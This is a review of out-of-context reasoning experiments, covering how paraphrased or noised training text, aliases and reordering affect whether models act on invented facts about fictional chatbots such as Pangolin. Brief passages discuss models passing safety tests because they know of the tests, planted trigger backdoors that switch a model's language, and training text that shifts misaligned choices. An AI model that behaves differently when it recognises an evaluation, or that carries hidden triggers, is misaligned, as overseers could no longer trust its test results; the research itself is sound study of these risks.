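# Paraphrase augmentation and alias tests in out-of-context reasoning experiments

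## What the experiments test and three ways a model could pass

Out-of-context reasoning experiments test whether a language model can act on a fact that appeared only in its training text. The experimenter invents a fact, so that the model cannot have learned it already, trains the model on text that states it, and then writes a prompt that requires the fact without repeating it. The facts are usually about fictional chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers every question in German. Paraphrase augmentation, a common technique in this work, adds many differently worded statements of the same fact to the training text. An alias test replaces the chatbot's name in the prompt with another way of referring to it, such as "Latent's AI assistant", where Latent is the fictional company that makes Pangolin. Both techniques bear on whether a model that answers in German has learned something about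 the chatbot or only that one word tends to appear near another.

### Descriptions and demonstrations

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Training runs the program over a very large amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, to raise the probability of the word that really came next. To write an answer, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats. Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as a fact. Training on "The capital of France is Paris" adjusts the weights to make "Paris" more likely after those words, and any ability to answer questions about France is a by-product.

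Finetuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. These texts can describe a chatbot's behaviour ("The Pangolin chatbot answers in German") or demonstrate it, for instance with an English question followed by a German reply. Only demonstrations directly train the model to do what the test requires, because a description is an English sentence that the model can predict well without using any German.

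Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, ran the two kinds of training as separate stages. They first finetuned models on articles and stories about a fictional character with two habits, then on 1,000 question-and-response pairs that showed only one of the habits. After training on the documents alone, the models showed either habit at a rate of 0% or close to it in ordinary conversation. So for a model to act on a description, the prompt must contain a trigger, which in the simplest experiments is the chatbot's name.

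### What counts as out-of-context reasoning

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning without that reasoning appearing in the context window, the text the model can read while it answers. For example, a model might be asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If it replies "Camilo José Cela" at once, without first writing down 1989, it has presumably combined two facts internally, though it could also have memorised the answer. Evans concedes that when it comes to telling the two apart, "Often we do not know for sure." Researchers can only pick questions whose answers are unlikely to be stated directly in the training text, and questions about invented chatbots serve that purpose well.

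An earlier definition was stricter about the link between training and test. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Pangolin, required the prompt and the training document to be related in a non-obvious way that takes a "sophisticated semantic understanding" of both to grasp, though it did not define that phrase rigorously. *Generalization or Hallucination?* uses the term more loosely, to cover deducing implications by associating concepts, even concepts with no causal link. Association is the mechanism in this definition, so a result can meet it without meeting the 2023 one, which excludes bare word association. For the chatbots, out-of-context reasoning means using facts learned in training to reach an answer when neither the facts nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt or the output.

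In the running example, the experimenter finetunes a model on statements describing Pangolin as a chatbot that answers in German, themselves written without any German. The test prompt names Pangolin, contains an English question about today's weather, and ends where the chatbot's reply would begin. The model passes if it replies in German. Berglund and colleagues point out that a model could also produce the same reply because the prompt contained an instruction to use German or because the training text contained that exact exchange, so a careful experimenter rules out both possibilities.

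Safety researchers care about the outcome because training text includes papers on how laboratories test AI systems, and a model that could act on such descriptions might pass a safety test only because it knew about the test. Descriptions can also change behaviour directly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's original training text, and its choice of the misaligned option in test scenarios fell from 45% to 9%, while documents about misbehaving systems raised it to 51%. OpenAI notes in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* that Tice and colleagues did not test whether their method carries over to frontier models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents discussing a model's intended behaviour changed which values it learned from identical later finetuning.

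### Three explanations of a German answer

If the finetuned model replies in German, the simplest explanation is lexical matching. "Pangolin" and "German" appeared close together throughout the finetuning text, and the model may have learned only that association. The name in the prompt would then raise the probability of "German" and of text associated with it, including German sentences.

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, show how easily this happens. They finetuned models on invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria, and then measured two ratios:

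$$\text{comparison ratio}=\frac{p(t\mid r,h)}{p(t'\mid r,h)}\qquad\text{negation ratio}=\frac{p(t\mid r,h)}{p(t\mid \neg r,h)}$$

Here *h* is the country, *r* the words "the capital city is", *t* the right city and *t′* some other city, while ¬*r* replaces "is" with "is not". A model that knows the fact should score well above 1 on both ratios. After training on plain statements, the models had a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1, even though the training text worded each fact in ten ways. They favoured Copperton over other cities, but did so about as much after "The capital city of Andoria is not". A Pangolin model of this kind would presumably answer in German even if every training sentence had said that Pangolin does not.

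Such a model can still look competent on simple questions. LLaMA 3 8B, trained on the plain statements, scored 100% on questions about single facts but 38.8% on questions that combined two facts. Zhang and colleagues then wrote text that never favoured the right pairing, for example by giving each of several cities a colour and identifying the capital only by its colour. The two-fact score rose to 92.5%, so the weakness came from what the plain text made easy to learn.

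A second possibility is name-bound storage, in which the model has stored a usable fact about Pangolin but can retrieve it only from the name. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) found this kind of storage in small models trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. When the training text varied the wording of each biography, the models encoded a person's birthplace or employer almost entirely at the person's name, where a simple probe of the model's internal state could recover it. When each person had a single fixed biography, the information was spread across the words of the text. Those models could recite the biographies, but no amount of later question-and-answer training enabled them to answer questions about people left out of that training. These results suggest that varied wording leads a model to link a fact to its subject rather than to a particular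 sentence.

A model that has learned a fact may have tied it to one form of a person's name rather than to the person. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same factual questions using different names for the same subject. One model, Pythia-12B, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but called Jack Back, Guetta's pseudonym, an actor. Changes to punctuation or accents reduced accuracy only a little, while aliases and abbreviations reduced it much more. The names were still connected, since how often a subject appeared in training under all its names helped to predict accuracy, beyond the frequency of the name used in the question. The researchers conclude that factual memory is "neither purely surface-specific nor fully surface-invariant", which puts large models somewhere between storing facts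 by name and storing them by person.

That explanation is concept-mediated behaviour, in which the model has formed an internal representation of the chatbot that can be activated by anything identifying it, whether the name, the maker or a roundabout description. The character experiments by Hahm and colleagues give this some support, because the trigger was a habit rather than a name. One of their characters, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also talks people out of their friendships. After a model was trained on documents about Ducky, prompts that asked only for the rubber-duck style made it discourage friendships in 45% of responses. The same prompts had no such effect on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents.

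A further result makes it less certain that the model recalled Ducky from the style and then adopted Ducky's other habit. The researchers added documents about a different character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, and then finetuned the model on demonstrations of the rubber-duck style. The model began to recommend whisky in 64% of responses, although no character in the documents both used that style and recommended whisky. A chain of links from habit to habit explains this at least as well as a stored picture of any one character.

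In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) reversed the Pangolin example and found the same ambiguity. They finetuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, placed German replies in its conversation history, and asked for its name. It called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it was shown no replies, and no keyword in the question could have prompted that answer. The result did not hold for the other two chatbots, one that gives wrong yes-or-no answers and one that uses words beginning with vowels, or for the smaller GPT-4o mini. The model may have worked out the behaviour from the replies and then recalled which chatbot behaves that way. Or, as Imran and colleagues also suggest, training may have brought the name and the description so close together inside the model that activating one activates the other. They propose harder questions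 to distinguish the two explanations, such as which chatbot would *not* have written these replies.

### The trigger and the response

Discussions of these results often conflate two questions. The first is whether the model recognises the trigger by its words or by what it refers to. The second is whether the model responds by reproducing a stored string or by using a general ability. A fluent German answer about the weather is good evidence that the model uses a general ability, since no training sentence contained that answer, but it is very weak evidence about how the model recognises the trigger.

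The developers of the Gaperon family of models planted triggers during the original training, each a fixed sequence of three Latin words, that switch the model's output from English to French or German. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, rearranged the three words of the French trigger. Every order except full reversal worked at least 96% of the time, and full reversal worked about 70% of the time. Scrambling the pieces inside the words destroyed the effect. The model therefore tolerates reordering because it responds to the presence of certain words, without using their meaning.

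The model's response cannot be copied, because after the switch it continues in French whatever English passage came before. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the real triggers with look-alike Latin strings of the same length to find which attention heads (the components that carry information from one position in the text to another) respond to the trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter model, five of the ten most important heads for the French trigger were also among the ten most important for ordinary French context. For German, the overlap was six. A purely lexical trigger can thus activate the model's normal language ability, and "Pangolin" could work in the same way.

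The response a model has to produce also affects how hard a test is. Quokka, another of the 2023 chatbots, answers everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". In one breakdown by chatbot, with names in the prompt and paraphrased descriptions in training, the largest GPT-3 model scored 1.0 on Quokka's sentence and 0.0 on Pangolin's German. Pangolin illustrates the test clearly, but it was not easy for the models of the time. The Quokka score shows that the model linked the name to the right sentence, which it could do by storing the sentence as a string.

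### What each explanation predicts

Experimenters can partly distinguish the explanations by changing either the training text or the trigger. The alias row below assumes that the experimenter has added link documents, which connect the alias to the name without mentioning the task, such as "Latent released Pangolin". A trigger absent from training might be "the assistant named after a scaly anteater".

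| Change | Lexical matching | Name-bound storage | Concept-mediated behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence repeated, name in prompt | German | Little or no German | Little or no German |
| Many paraphrases, name in prompt | German, with no gain from variety as such | German | German |
| Alias in prompt | English, unless the alias shares words with the descriptions | German only if the model first recovers the name | German, about as often as with the name |
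| Trigger absent from training | English | German only if general knowledge leads to the name | German whenever the trigger identifies the chatbot |

Repetition looks like the cleanest test of lexical matching, because it supplies all the co-occurrence that lexical matching needs. In the 2023 experiments, repetition failed and paraphrases brought some success, which is evidence against the simplest form of lexical matching. A slightly more complex form could still explain the results. A model that sees a single wording may learn to expect "German" only after the exact words "The Pangolin chatbot answers in", which do not occur in the test prompt. Paraphrases would then help the model associate "Pangolin" with "German" outside that sentence, without giving it knowledge about a chatbot. The ten wordings in the Andoria experiment left the models in much the same state, so success after paraphrasing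 does not by itself rule out word association.

Aliases make it harder for a model to pass by lexical matching, as long as the link documents and the descriptions share no telling words. They are less good at separating name-bound storage from concept-mediated behaviour. A model that silently turns "Latent's AI assistant" into "Pangolin" and then looks up the fact gives the same German reply as one that represents the chatbot directly. The first model should give that reply less often, because going through the name adds a step that can fail. But a low alias score, which the 2023 experiments mostly produced, could also mean that the model never learned from the link documents that Latent makes Pangolin. An experimenter has to test for that knowledge separately before interpreting the score.

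## Training on one repeated sentence and on 300 paraphrases

Paraphrasing the training text goes back to two experiments that Berglund and colleagues ran in 2023. Both were one-hop tests. The prompt named the chatbot, so the model needed only one learned fact, the chatbot's task. In Experiment 1a, they trained GPT-3 on many copies of a single sentence about each chatbot, and it failed almost completely. In Experiment 1b, they replaced the copies with different wordings of the same facts, and the model began to perform some of the tasks. GPT-3 is very weak by current standards, but Evans, who managed the project, still recommends the papers of that period for their experimental designs, which experimenters can reuse today.

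### Copies of one sentence

The test used seven chatbots, each with one task. Pangolin answers in German, Quokka replies with a fixed sentence, Albatross answers incorrectly, Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, Kakapo picks out the name in a text, and Narwhal labels a text as positive or negative. The test covered six base models, which have had no further training in following instructions. Four came from the GPT-3 family and two from the LLaMA-1 family.

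In the default format, the prompt stated that Pangolin "is given the input" "What's the weather like?" and ended with "Pangolin:". Each chatbot had 100 test inputs. An automatic check marked every reply right or wrong, and the overall score was the average of the seven accuracies:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{c=1}^{7}\frac{\text{correct replies as chatbot }c}{100}$$

A model that answers perfectly as one chatbot and fails as the other six therefore scores 14%. This matters when interpreting the results because most scores in these experiments are low.

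For Experiment 1a, Berglund and colleagues finetuned the largest model, GPT-3-175B, on 300 copies of one sentence per chatbot. They trained for up to five epochs (passes through the training set), which meant up to 1,500 exposures to each sentence, in case learning the facts required that much repetition. The best score was 6%, compared with 2% for the same model before finetuning. The researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic marking of one task. This is plausible, since a 28-point gain on a single chatbot would be enough to produce it.

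One epoch also gave a better score than five. The results are so close to the baseline that this difference may mean nothing, but it is no evidence that the model just needed to see the sentence more often.

### How the researchers made the paraphrases

In ordinary training text a fact turns up many times in different phrasings, and a file of identical sentences is nothing like that. To make their data more realistic, Berglund and colleagues had ChatGPT reword the descriptions:

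1. They wrote five versions of each description by hand. They did this for ten chatbots: the seven in the test and three auxiliary chatbots, whose only purpose was to supply demonstrations. (The sentence that they repeated in Experiment 1a was one of the five, picked arbitrarily.)
2. They showed ChatGPT a random sample of the handwritten sentences, in random order, and asked for 30 "much more varied sentences". The request told it to change the phrasing and writing style, to keep its sentences sufficiently different from the examples, and to include certain required phrases in each one, such as "German" or "AI assistant".
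3. They split the output at the line breaks and threw away any sentence that did not contain all the required phrases.
4. They repeated the request until they had 300 descriptions for each chatbot, which takes at least ten requests per chatbot even if the filter rejects nothing.
5. They checked by hand that none of the sentences demonstrated the task.

One paraphrase of "The Pangolin AI replies in German" was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". The paraphrases varied a good deal in style, and some added information.

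The filter in step 3 is needed because a model asked for variety will sometimes leave out the fact. For example, a sentence praising Pangolin as a gifted linguist doesn't specify which language the finetuned model should use. The filter also requires every description of a chatbot to contain the same key words. "Pangolin" and "German" therefore occur together about as often in the paraphrases as in the copies in Experiment 1a, so more frequent co-occurrence is unlikely to explain any gain.

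The last ingredient was a set of 50 demonstrations for each of the three auxiliary chatbots. In one example the text tells the model that it is Oryx, responding to a user in training, and the user asks "How are you?" A line marked as thinking then states that Oryx must respond in French, and the reply is "Bien." The hope was that the model would learn from such cases that a chatbot's description predicts its behaviour, and would carry this over to chatbots for which it had seen only descriptions. None of the seven test tasks had a demonstration, and the test prompt used a different format without the thinking line. The complete training set came to

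$$300\times 10+50\times 3=3{,}150\ \text{documents},$$

of which the demonstrations made up just under 5%.

Two years later, Imran and colleagues used nearly the same method in their experiments with GPT-4o. They wrote five question-and-answer pairs about each chatbot, expanded them to 300, and checked the result for accidental demonstrations. The main change was that they split each pair into a user's message and an assistant's reply, because GPT-4o is a chat model.

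### Scores with and without paraphrases

GPT-3-175B scored 17% after one epoch of training on the paraphrases alone. Training on demonstrations without paraphrases left its score at the baseline, and training on both produced the highest score.

| Descriptions of each chatbot | Demonstrations of auxiliary tasks | Score of GPT-3-175B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before finetuning) | No | 2% |
| 300 copies of one sentence | No | At most 6% |
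| Copies of one sentence, same dataset size | Yes | About 0% |
| 300 paraphrases | No | 17% |
| 300 paraphrases | Yes, 50 per task | 37% |

The demonstrations added 20 points when the model was trained on varied descriptions, but nothing when it was trained on copies of one sentence. The demonstrations may teach the model to act on what it has stored about a chatbot, and training on copies may leave it with nothing stored that it can use. The demonstrations also give the model practice in replying as a named chatbot, which might help even if they don't teach it to use the descriptions.

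The 17% score with paraphrases alone could come almost entirely from one chatbot, since a perfect score on Quokka's fixed sentence would account for 14 points of it. The published breakdown by chatbot covers only the runs with demonstrations, so it can't rule this out. The 37% score is better evidence that the method worked on several chatbots, because it can't come from one alone.

Berglund and colleagues also varied the proportion of paraphrases while keeping the dataset size fixed, so longer training could not explain a higher score. Accuracy was about zero at 0% paraphrases and already significantly above the 2% baseline at 10%. If they applied that proportion evenly, each chatbot had about 30 paraphrases and 270 copies, so a fairly small number of paraphrases made a difference even when copies greatly outnumbered them. These runs also included the auxiliary demonstrations, so they don't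 establish that 10% would be enough without them.

In the blog post *some quick follow up experiments to taken out of context*, a researcher relays the original team's report that adding more paraphrases from their ChatGPT procedure brought no improvement. The researcher then asked GPT-4 for "creative" versions, such as reports and poems, one of which presents Narwhal as a "Sentiment Detective". The experiments used davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3-175B that gave basically the same results as the original. The new text raised performance on the calling-code task by 70 points and on the German task from 0% to 20%. Two other tasks gained about 8 points, and the rest gained nothing. Adding still more creative text brought no further gains and lowered performance on the auxiliary tasks, presumably because the demonstrations had become a smaller part of the training set.

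So there is nothing special about the number 300. An experimenter who gets a null result with 300 similar sentences has reason to try a more varied set before concluding that the model cannot do the task, although, judging by the German score, even the varied set fell far short of reliable success.

### Recalling a description and acting on it

A model that answers in English as Pangolin may have failed to learn the description, or it may have learned it and failed to act on it. To distinguish these cases, Berglund and colleagues tested whether finetuned models could state a chatbot's task. They used 50 prompts that had not appeared in training and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right keywords. With enough training data, even the smallest models achieved the best possible score on this test, but they improved much less at carrying out the tasks. Larger models needed less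 data for both.

This result is a reason to measure recall separately, because a model's failure to act on a fact is not evidence that training failed to teach it the fact. But keyword matching is a lenient test of recall. A model that only associates "Pangolin" with "German" would pass, so a high score doesn't show that the model has stored a usable fact.

Recall also seems to need less varied text. The same team's second experiment, on whether models learn to favour reliable sources, described 60 chatbots without any paraphrases. Two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of them, the training text also included an unattributed description that agreed with one of the outlets. GPT-3-175B then had to describe the other 20. When one outlet had always been right, the model gave that outlet's version 98% of the time. It was completing a kind of sentence that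 it had seen in training, which is easier than answering an unfamiliar prompt. Even so, it had clearly retained facts about individual chatbots from unparaphrased text, whereas the copies in Experiment 1a failed to get models to act on the descriptions.

The line between the two is not always sharp in a model's answers. For example, a model replying as Aardvark might write "calling code" and then the number. It has then recalled the task in writing and only has to continue a text that already states what is wanted. Berglund and colleagues looked through ten answers per task and found none in which the model recited a description before answering. But *some quick follow up experiments to taken out of context* found many answers that named the task before completing it. Counting only direct answers cut the score from 34% to 17%. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt to show the expected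 format returned the strict score to about the earlier level, which suggests that the model could often answer directly but that the original prompt had not made clear that it should.

### The gap to instructions in the prompt

Some failures are unrelated to out-of-context reasoning. A model that doesn't know the calling code for Zimbabwe will fail at Aardvark's task even if the prompt states the task. Berglund and colleagues therefore ran an in-context version, with the instruction itself in the prompt, such as "Answer the question in German". Because base models are not trained to follow instructions, they also put a fixed set of worked examples of other tasks before the instruction.

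Models did consistently better with the instruction in the prompt than with the description in their training data. For GPT-3, this gap was wider in the model with 175 billion weights than in the one with 6.7 billion. In *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a talk given three months after the paper, Evans (2023) described the one-hop results more favourably than the paper did, calling them "fairly close to the in-context performance".

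With paraphrases and demonstrations, the four GPT-3 models scored 10%, 14%, 29% and 37% from smallest to largest. This increase may not show that larger models are better at out-of-context reasoning, because they are also better at the tasks when the instruction is in the prompt. Evans said that after a rough correction for this, out-of-context performance did not improve very much with scale. The team had no rigorous way to make the correction, and the ratio between in-context and out-of-context scores did not follow a consistent pattern. The in-context version of the test is easy to run and gives a rough upper limit on out-of-context performance. If a model cannot follow "Answer the question in German" in the prompt, its failure to answer in German as Pangolin tells us little about its out-of-context reasoning.

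### Mixing in web text and changing the tasks

Berglund and colleagues tested whether their results depended on training only on statements about chatbots. They mixed their paraphrased descriptions and demonstrations with OpenWebText, a public collection of ordinary web pages. Raising OpenWebText's share of the data from zero to 35% reduced accuracy slightly. The total drop was still modest at 80%, so the effect does not require training only on text about chatbots.

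The researchers acknowledge that this setup differs greatly from a language model's original training. Even in the 80% mixture, a fifth of the data concerned ten invented chatbots, while a real document about a particular safety test would be a tiny fraction of a model's training data.

The researchers had chosen the seven tasks ad hoc, which was another possible weakness. They selected a second set automatically from Natural Instructions, a large public collection of language tasks. They dropped tasks with long inputs, tested one of the smaller GPT-3 models on the rest with instructions in the prompt, and discarded those on which it did badly. From each remaining category they took the task that this model did best, and then removed any whose inputs revealed the task. Of the ten tasks left, they used two for demonstrations, because demonstrations of those two improved accuracy on the other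 tasks most.

Accuracy again rose with model size, so the trend is unlikely to have been due to the choice of the original seven tasks, and in particular to Quokka's fixed sentence, which was not in the new set. But the selection favoured success, because it kept tasks that a GPT-3 model already handled well and the demonstrations that worked best. The replication also tested only the effect of scale and did not repeat the comparison between copies and paraphrases.

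GPT-3 had met all of these kinds of task in its original training. Berglund and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest novel tasks as a tougher test. *Some quick follow up experiments to taken out of context* tested six novel tasks, with 300 paraphrases for each. For example, one chatbot gives the month of a holiday, another replies to a number with a much larger one, and a third names an object's shape if the input is in capitals and its colour if it isn't. The larger of the two models tested improved on the holiday and number tasks, which were probably the easiest, and showed no real gain on the others. Scores varied widely between tasks, training runs and prompt formats, so a failure on any one task is weak evidence.

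### Whether paraphrasing was "necessary and sufficient"

Berglund and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing is "necessary and sufficient for out-of-context reasoning in our setup", and Evans repeated the phrase in the talk. The words "in our setup" limit the paper's claim to the conditions it tested.

The evidence that paraphrases are "necessary" is that GPT-3-175B failed when trained on copies of one sentence, with and without demonstrations, and succeeded once paraphrases replaced some of the copies. The dataset size stayed the same, so the amount of training cannot explain the difference. This is good evidence that repeating one sentence was not enough for that model under those training settings. However, the researchers took the settings from a simpler, earlier version of the task and did not tune them for these experiments, so the settings may suit paraphrases better than copies.

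Later work on factual learning gives a reason to suspect this. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) compares training on source texts word for word with training on paraphrases of them, at different batch sizes (the number of texts a model processes before each adjustment of its weights). With small batches, paraphrases helped models with at least 7 billion weights learn facts. The advantage shrank as batches grew, and at a batch size of 256 the original texts worked better for the models with 7 and 13 billion weights. At 1,024, paraphrasing brought no consistent improvement. The paper attributes this to larger batches mixing more general text into every step, which keeps the model from overfitting (fitting the exact wording at the expense of anything more general).

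Batch size would also explain a disagreement between earlier papers. Chang and colleagues (2024) used batches of 2,048 and found that paraphrasing made factual learning worse, while Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 and found that it helped.

The GPT-3 runs in the chatbot experiments used a batch size of 8, and the data for Experiment 1a contained no general text. If the overfitting explanation is right, these were close to the worst possible conditions for training on copies. However, *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* measures knowledge of facts, and the chatbot experiments suggest that models can know facts without acting on them. The paper's results therefore do not imply that training on copies in large batches would have made GPT-3 answer as Pangolin. A direct test would mix copies of one sentence with web text and use larger batches. The web-text runs of 2023 were similar,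 but they used only paraphrased descriptions.

Paraphrases were "sufficient" only in the sense that the average score rose above that of an untrained model. With paraphrases alone, GPT-3-175B got 83% of the test wrong, and even with demonstrations it never answered in German as Pangolin under the default prompt. Training on 300 paraphrases therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can use a fact. Experimenters should report results for each chatbot, because an average can hide a complete failure on the one they are studying.

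The result may also depend on the particular sentences ChatGPT wrote. The researchers trained each model three times with different random seeds but kept the training and test texts the same, so their error bars cover chance variation in training but not variation in the texts. The large gain on calling codes from more inventive text suggests that variation in the texts can have a big effect.

The comparison was between one wording and hundreds, with no intermediate condition to isolate what the extra wordings contributed. The paraphrases changed the vocabulary, style and word order all at once, and sometimes added information. Evans suspected that order mattered and said that a model won't really internalise a fact unless the training text presents it in more than one order. A useful intermediate condition would have been to repeat each of the five handwritten sentences 60 times, giving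 the same 300 documents per chatbot without using ChatGPT. If that had worked nearly as well, a handful of wordings would have been enough; otherwise, the next step would have been to change one feature of the sentences at a time.

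## Choosing what to vary: phrasing, word order or random noise

Other experiments varied one feature of the training text at a time: random words in the input, the order of the facts, the order of name and description, or the genre of the text. Nearly all tested whether a model could answer questions about what it had read, which is easier than acting on a description. The results are therefore better evidence of how a fact becomes retrievable than of why a model acts on it.

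### Why identical copies stop teaching

Training lowers the next-word loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each word of a text. For a text of *T* words,

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(s_t\mid s_{<t})$$

where $s_t$ is the word at position *t* and $s_{<t}$, its prefix, is everything before it. In "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", the last term is the loss on "German" after the exact prefix "The Pangolin chatbot answers in". No term depends on what the model would write after "Pangolin is given the input", which is how the test prompt begins.

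Copies of the sentence repeat the same loss terms, which have less effect as the model improves, until further copies teach it almost nothing. If the model gives the right word a probability of *p*, a training step raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.1, the loss is about 2.3 and 1 − *p* is 0.9. At *p* = 0.99, both are about 0.01, so the increase in the score is ninety times smaller. Most training software rescales its steps, so this ratio is only a rough guide.

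A model trained on repeated copies of a sentence saying that the chatbot Pangolin answers in German can learn to predict "German" without using the chatbot's name. If no other training sentence contains "answers in", those two words are enough, and further copies do little to connect German with Pangolin.

Paraphrases make this shortcut less useful. "Ask Pangolin anything and expect German" and "Pangolin's replies are always in German" have different prefixes and mainly share the name. A model that uses the name to predict "German" does well on both, and on new wordings too, though the link it learns may still be only a word association. The 2023 training schedule made the contrast between paraphrases and copies as large as possible. With 300 paraphrases and a single epoch, GPT-3 trained on each paraphrase once, whereas in the runs on copies it trained on one sentence at least 300 times.

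If this account is right, exact copies should help at first and then stop helping. That pattern appears in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, whose experiments trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on documents too recent to be in its original training data. With a batch size of 64, the 7-billion-parameter model got better at drawing conclusions from a document for about 20 exposures to the original text, then got sharply worse. When the training text cycled through the original and nine paraphrases, the model kept improving until about 40 exposures.

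By then the model had seen each of the ten versions only about four times. If exact repetition were the only problem, the model should have been able to train on ten versions for much longer. Paraphrases of one document still share its names, its terms and much of its order, and a model can presumably overfit to those too. The figure of 20 won't apply directly to other experiments, because these documents were long and general text filled the rest of each batch. Still, the GPT-3 runs on copies went far beyond 20.

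### Adding noise without rewording

A more direct test would change the prefix and leave the wording, the order and the facts alone. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, came close to this. During training they replaced randomly chosen input tokens, either with a blank marker (masking) or with random tokens from the vocabulary, and made a new selection on every pass. The model still had to predict the original words:

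$$L_{\text{noise}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(s_t\mid \tilde{s}_{<t})$$

Here $\tilde{s}_{<t}$ is the damaged prefix, and the target $s_t$ is unchanged. In the running example, the model might receive "The Pangolin umbrella answers in" and have to predict "German".

One of their datasets describes 24 fictitious companies. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on these descriptions, asked it questions such as who founded a company, and had another language model mark the answers. The table gives compute in units of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, including those used to write any extra text.

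| Training text | Accuracy | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 13.6% | 20 |
| Original text, random tokens masked | 27.6% | 30 |
| Original text, random tokens swapped | 26.4% | 30 |
| Tenfold paraphrases | 27.4% | 198 |
| Tenfold paraphrases, random tokens masked | 43.4% | 297 |
| Tenfold descriptions of how entities relate | 36.1% | 295 |
| Tenfold descriptions of how entities relate, random tokens masked | 53.1% | 295 |

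Masking scored about the same as tenfold paraphrasing with 15% of the compute. The 0.2-point difference is not meaningful, since masking scored 26.8% in the paper's main comparison. The "tenfold" paraphrases contained only 4.7 times as many tokens as the original text. The entity descriptions contained nearly ten times as many, so their higher score may partly reflect the amount of text.

Noise adds no new phrasing or information, and if anything it makes the sentences harder to understand. Part of the benefit of paraphrases must therefore come from something else, at least for question answering, and the obvious candidate is reduced overfitting to exact prefixes. The learning curves are consistent with this. Under ordinary training, the loss on held-out questions reached its minimum within seven epochs and then rose steeply, while with noise it stayed stable.

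In the same experiment, Pulivarthi and colleagues also tried replacing tokens with words that another model rated as plausible in context, such as "support" for "lead". This method is closer to paraphrasing than random noise is, but it scored only 21.2% on the company questions. It scored highest on one of the other three datasets, so random noise is not always better.

The paraphrases probably did more than protect against overfitting. Masking alone added 14.0 points to ordinary training, paraphrasing alone added 13.8, and the two together added 29.8, slightly more than the sum. If both had only stopped the model from memorising prefixes, the second should have added much less once the first was in place. The result doesn't prove that paraphrasing had another benefit, because the compute figures imply roughly ten passes over the paraphrased text, which could have been enough for the model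 to memorise the paraphrases too without masking.

The size of the effect depends on the model. On the same company questions, masking raised Qwen3-14B's score from 9.1% to 12.9%, and swapping in random tokens raised Llama-2-7B's score from 9.9% to 14.9%. Replacing 15% to 30% of the tokens worked best, and most of the advantage on the company questions disappeared at 50%.

Masking only informative keywords, which presumably included many company names, gave just 17.7%. Hiding the name would be counterproductive if the model should learn to rely on it. Someone adapting the method to Pangolin could exempt the chatbot's name from the noise, although Pulivarthi and colleagues did not test this.

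Answering "Who founded this company?" requires only recall. Based on the noise results, noisy copies would probably help a model recall that Pangolin answers in German, but the results don't show that the model would then answer in German.

### Reordering the facts about one subject

Random noise does not change the order of sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li reordered the sentences in their invented biographies, which allow a direct comparison between rewording and reordering.

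Each biography had six sentences, one each for the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The researchers drew each sentence from about 50 templates for that fact. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on the biographies, finetuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and asked it the same kinds of questions about the other half. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly.

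| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, same order | 41% |
| One wording, five orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Five orders of the same six sentences did far better than five wordings in a fixed order. The benefit came from seeing the same person's facts in several arrangements. A single shuffle, which gave each person a different arrangement but still only one, did not help. It also usually moved the birth date away from the name. In the fixed order, the birth date always came straight after the name, and it was the only fact the model could often retrieve, at 33%.

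Probing the model's internal state partway through a biography showed why. When each person had one fixed biography, a probe identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model may have learned something like "born on this date and educated at this university, therefore employed at Meta". After training on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe identified all six facts almost perfectly before the text mentioned any of them.

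A second probe read the model's state after it had processed only the person's name. The probe's accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions, so the facts the model had stored under the name were the ones it could retrieve.

This extends the prefix explanation from words to facts. In a fixed biography, the earlier facts predict the employer just as well as the name does. Shuffling leaves the name as the only reliable predictor. Repeating the full name in every sentence, instead of using "he" or "she", had a similar effect without any rewording or shuffling, and raised the probe's early accuracy on employers from about 2% to more than 50%. Experimenters could easily take the same precaution when their chatbot descriptions run to several sentences.

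Varying the text about some people also improved accuracy on others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, and left the text about the original group unchanged. Accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books had no such effect. The model seems to have learned where to store such facts from the added biographies, and to have stored the original group's facts in the same place.

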